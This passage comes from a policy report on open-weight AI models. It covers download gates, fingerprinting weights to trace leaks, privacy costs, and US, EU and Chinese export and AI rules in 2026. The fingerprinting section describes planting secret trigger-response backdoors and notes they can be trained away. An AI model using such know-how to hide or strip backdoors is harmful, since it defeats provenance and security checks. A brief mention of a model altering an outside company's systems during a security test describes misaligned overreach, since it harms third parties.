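A gate can also record what users agreed to. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a language model whose developers published its training recipe and identified all of its data. Users must still pass a gate on Hugging Face, which records that they accepted an acceptable-use policy. That record could help the developers show that a user knew the rules. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone redistribute it, and people who get it from a third party may never see the policy.

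Verified names would make the record more useful, because the developers could tell the police or a court whom to look for. But the developers would first need to learn of the misuse and connect it to their model, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine.

The most dependable benefit of a download gate is to honest users, because the publisher can email everyone who passed it if a backdoor or another serious flaw is discovered. The insurer's engineer would then hear about the problem even if nobody at her company reads the model's page. The publisher needs only a working email address for this, not proof of identity, and existing gates already collect email addresses. The warning wouldn't reach people who got the model from a repackager unless the repackager passed it on.

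### Tracing a leak with fingerprints

A publisher could give each approved user a slightly different copy of the weights, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the user who received it. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes a way to mark copies like this. Sentient, where Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath work, promotes the technique as a way to charge companies that host its models.

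Sentient trains the model on secret pairs of questions and unusual responses. The model otherwise behaves as before. If someone suspects that a hosted service is using a particular copy without permission, they ask the service one of the secret questions and check for the matching response. To trace leaks, a publisher would put different pairs in each user's copy and keep a list of who received which.

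The main technical difficulty is that the fingerprints have to survive further training. Earlier methods could add at most about 100 fingerprints without making the model noticeably worse. Oh and colleagues say their method can add tens of thousands. In their test, about 4,000 remained after fine-tuning intended to remove them, compared with fewer than 100 for a simpler method.

The fingerprints must also stay secret, because anyone who knows them can easily train them away. Asking a fingerprint question reveals it to whoever runs the model, so Sentient uses each question-and-answer pair only once. Tse and colleagues think marks in weights can generally be removed with some effort, but that they make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards. An independent test against people trying hard to remove the marks would be more convincing than Sentient's own test.

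Fingerprints would work best for a leak like LLaMA's, because the publisher could download the public copy and test it on its own machines without revealing the test questions to the leaker. Fingerprints wouldn't help against a criminal who keeps the model private, because the publisher couldn't query it. A match would also show only which copy leaked, not who leaked it, since an intruder may have stolen the files from an approved researcher.

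The scheme also conflicts with other security measures. Each copy would have different hashes, so users could no longer confirm that they have the same files as everyone else, and the publisher would have to sign each copy separately. A fingerprint is technically a backdoor, since it is a hidden response to a secret trigger. The insurer's engineer would have to trust the publisher that it was harmless, and a backdoor scanner might flag it.

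These problems are manageable with 50 users but much harder to manage with thousands. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 0.8 terabytes, so 50 copies would need about 40 terabytes. Ten thousand copies would need about 8,000 terabytes, unless the publisher produced each copy on request and then deleted it.

### Costs to legitimate users

An identity check creates a list of who uses a model and, if users must state their purpose, why. That list could reveal a company's unannounced product. If it leaked or a court ordered its release, it could also endanger a researcher investigating a government or a powerful company. One of the main attractions of open weights is that people can work with sensitive material without telling anyone else, and an identity check removes part of that privacy.

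Rules based on nationality or employer exclude people regardless of their intentions. The June 2026 order would have barred Anthropic's foreign staff from models their own company built. A similar rule for downloads could allow some members of a university laboratory to open the files but not their colleagues. Tse and colleagues count work on neglected languages and in poorly served regions among the benefits of open weights. Many people who do this work belong to small institutions that a foreign publisher has never heard of.

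Gates can already limit how researchers get and use medical models. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 such models, of which 23 had no gate. Only 15 had both no gate and an approved open-source licence. Some gates also add conditions that the licence lacks. Prov-GigaPath's access form, for example, restricts the model to research, though its licence does not. CONCH's terms forbid commercial use of any model trained on its outputs.

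These figures show how common restrictions are, but not how much research they prevented. Some publishers may have released a medical model only because they could restrict who downloaded it, and in those cases the restrictions increased access.

How much restrictions would hinder defenders is also in dispute. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking governments not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. An identity check is much milder than the ban the companies opposed, so a signatory could still support checks on the most dangerous models.

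An identity check could still delay defenders during an attack. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in, which lasted about two and a half days. Manual approval can take two to three days, so a victim who applied when the attack began might have received the model after it was over. Large companies can avoid this delay by getting approval in advance, but a small hospital or town council is less likely to have applied for a model it did not expect to need.

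## What laws and official guidance require of developers, hubs and users

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary. As of December 2026, the laws that affect open-weight models mainly regulate developers and the companies that supply computing power. None of US export law, China's draft export controls, the EU's AI Act or the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require a publisher or hub to verify the identity of everyone who downloads published weights. The closest rule is a US one that requires sellers of AI chips to ask about their customers' customers.

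| Who must act | Binding | Voluntary | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU rules on general-purpose models; Chinese registration of certain technology exports | EU Code of Practice; US guidance and pre-release reviews | Chinese export licences for some weights |
| Hub | EU rules on handling reports of illegal content | Scanning, signing and gates | US bans on models that fail a safety review |
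| Cloud host | US licences for some data centres that serve Chinese companies | Checks on other customers | US liability for hosting Chinese models |
| Deploying organisation | Privacy law; EU product-security rules if it sells software | US guidance on secure development | US disclosure of Chinese models in use |

### Developers in the European Union

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers can skip the technical documentation, but not the other two duties, if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information and release it under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute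 it. Llama's terms are probably too restrictive to qualify, so a model can be open-weight and still get no exemption.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Publishing the weights would not exempt those models from the extra duties if their developers offered them in the EU.

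Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories promise to protect a systemic-risk model against theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The promise doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Protection against theft serves little purpose when anyone can download the same model or a better one. The developer must still assess the model's risks, and has to do most of that work while it can still decide not to publish.

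### Developers in the United States

US guidance for developers is mostly advisory. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act, but not restrict open weights at that time. The same month NIST, the government's standards institute, published voluntary secure-development practices for generative AI. In a January 2025 draft on misuse, also voluntary, it asked developers to estimate before release how much a model could help someone cause serious harm.

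An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary review in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the review omits the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can recall after release.

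US export law has also placed few restrictions on open weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It did not apply to weights that were already "published", as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. It also excluded closed models trained with less computing power than the largest published model.

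BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but it left the text in the regulations. An interim rule removed the classification on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The exclusion for published material predates the 2025 rule and is still in force. It covers software that the public can get without restrictions on sharing it. This can give publishers a reason to avoid identity checks. A publisher that lets everyone download a model is outside the export rules, but one that admits only verified users and forbids them to share the files might lose the exclusion and have to consider whether it needs a licence for some of those users.

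### The legal basis of the June 2026 directive

The order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

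Both provisions apply to exports, and using a hosted model probably does not count as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt never receives the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release of it. In three earlier opinions, it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think BIS lacks that power now.

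The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak, because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The order also covered every foreign national worldwide, although the military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

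The legal position on downloads is nearly the reverse. Handing over weights probably does count as releasing technology, so BIS would have a stronger case for requiring a licence while the weights are still private. After publication, the exclusion weakens that case. A developer that announced an open release in advance could presumably receive a letter like Anthropic's before the release date.

BIS can send such a letter quickly and without public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that the agency doesn't necessarily consult the other departments that review export licences first. He added that developers now understand BIS can restrict a model's spread if they bypass the voluntary process, according to S&P Global.

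### Chinese developers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, or unpublished material such as its source code, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best.

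No Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations. Four, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking condition could cover many more, because ranking in the top ten on a single measure, such as training efficiency, might be enough. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

China's proposed AI export controls would not cover weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish their next models before the rules take effect. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

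Until the ministries finish the list, Chinese companies must register exports of the 40 technologies in advance. This part of the announcement took effect immediately. Companies must give the recipient, user and intended use on the form, which they can do for a sale but not for a file that anyone can download. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open publication, according to ChinaTalk. A Chinese developer may therefore already have to register before uploading a large model, but the announcement doesn't make this clear.

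China's commerce ministry said the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. The US directive, by contrast, restricted hosted models but not published weights. If China adopts the draft, its developers could still sell access to their best models abroad while keeping the weights in China.

### Model hubs

Hubs have few legal duties specific to models. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires any service that hosts users' files to provide a way to report illegal content, but it doesn't impose a general duty to look for it. Hugging Face goes beyond that law by scanning every upload.

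The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) state that hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it. The Act also creates a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support the long-term development of free software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. These duties could be relevant to Hugging Face, which maintains libraries such as Transformers and Diffusers as well as hosting models.

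A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. Authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. An organisation that sells the software, or a product that contains it, is a manufacturer and has heavier duties. Loaders and inference servers are plainly software, but it is less clear whether a bare file of weights is, because the Act defines software as computer code.

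### Cloud hosts

The US interim rule of November 2026 comes closest to imposing a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. A company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

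These checks cover the use of chips, and the threshold is far above what someone needs to run a downloaded model. National Law Review calculates the threshold as 758 Nvidia H100 processors. Eleven H100s have enough memory to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so a Chinese company could run dozens of copies abroad without triggering the rule. Data centres inside the United States are exempt.

The rule can also apply when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It is unclear how this would apply to, for example, a Singapore developer that rents the chips, trains a model and publishes the weights for everyone, including Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions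 whether BIS has the power to impose all parts of the rule. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for the remote-access bill, which has not become law.

Hosting a Chinese open-weight model remains legal in the United States. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cited an Axios report that officials had considered an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host such models. They had also considered security warnings and sanctions on the developers. The order could have made a cloud company liable for damage from a backdoor that current scanners might not find.

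### Organisations that deploy models

By November, officials were discussing a milder requirement that American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and the government had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Two congressional committee chairmen had also opened an investigation and written to companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash.

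Even vague threats may influence a cautious company. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make "every regulated enterprise" avoid Chinese models. OpenAI would benefit if they did, but the prediction is plausible for an insurer, which has to explain its choices to a regulator. A disclosure rule would also need to define "Chinese model", because an American company might have fine-tuned and renamed one, and the "base model" tags on Hugging Face don't reliably record this.

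In the EU, an insurer's binding duties depend more on how it uses a model than on how it obtained it. The AI Act classes AI used to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, an insurer using one will have to supervise it and keep its logs. The Act does not list summarising claims as high-risk. Fine-tuning could in theory make the insurer the developer of a new general-purpose model, but European Commission guidelines from 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand claims would take a tiny fraction of that.

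If the insurer sold its claims software to other companies, it would become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. It would have to check the security of the components it used, including free ones, keep a software bill of materials and fix vulnerabilities for years after the sale. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. If attackers exploit a flaw in an open-source inference server, every company that sells a product containing the flaw has to report it, while the server's volunteer authors may have no legal duty.

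### The dispute over broader restrictions

In their July 2026 letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies also argued that open weights strengthen competition and may be among the most important routes to safety. Two days earlier, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent their own letter. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom said their products used open-weight models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes both letters and recommends punishing harmful conduct instead of banning code.

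The signatories have a financial interest in open models, which save start-ups money and create demand for Nvidia's chips. Their opponents also have money at stake. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) repeats one unnamed source's claim that the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Uren opposes a ban, partly because Hugging Face had just needed a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in.

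MacCarthy also calls a general ban a terrible idea, but argues that open-weight models should go through the same safety reviews as closed ones. He points to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing. He seems right, since a developer can't withdraw published weights if it later discovers a fault.

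MacCarthy would back the review with a ban on models that fail it, enforced through hubs and cloud companies. This part of his argument is more open to challenge. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because copies spread worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws, and that most people would not go looking for an illegal model.

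Both sides may be right about different users, since a ban would deter casual users more than people like those who shared the leaked LLaMA files. It would also work better for models that need rented machines than for those that fit on a personal computer. A review would be most effective before publication, but American law can't easily hold back a Chinese developer. MacCarthy therefore wants the two governments to cooperate, and would require every developer seeking access to the US market to follow American safety rules.

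A licensing scheme for weights would also raise a free-speech question in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court could reasonably decide either way on weights. Researchers also learn from studying them, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, and most people download them to run the model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless.

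If weights are speech, the design of the scheme matters a great deal, because American courts are wary of laws that require permission to speak. They have generally required such laws to provide clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. An unpublished letter to one company would be hard to defend under that standard. A public rule with a technical threshold would have a better chance, and Mayer Brown notes that BIS already has a temporary category in which it could publish one. A law that made publishers identify every downloader could face a similar challenge, because it would limit who may receive the files and prevent anonymous downloads.
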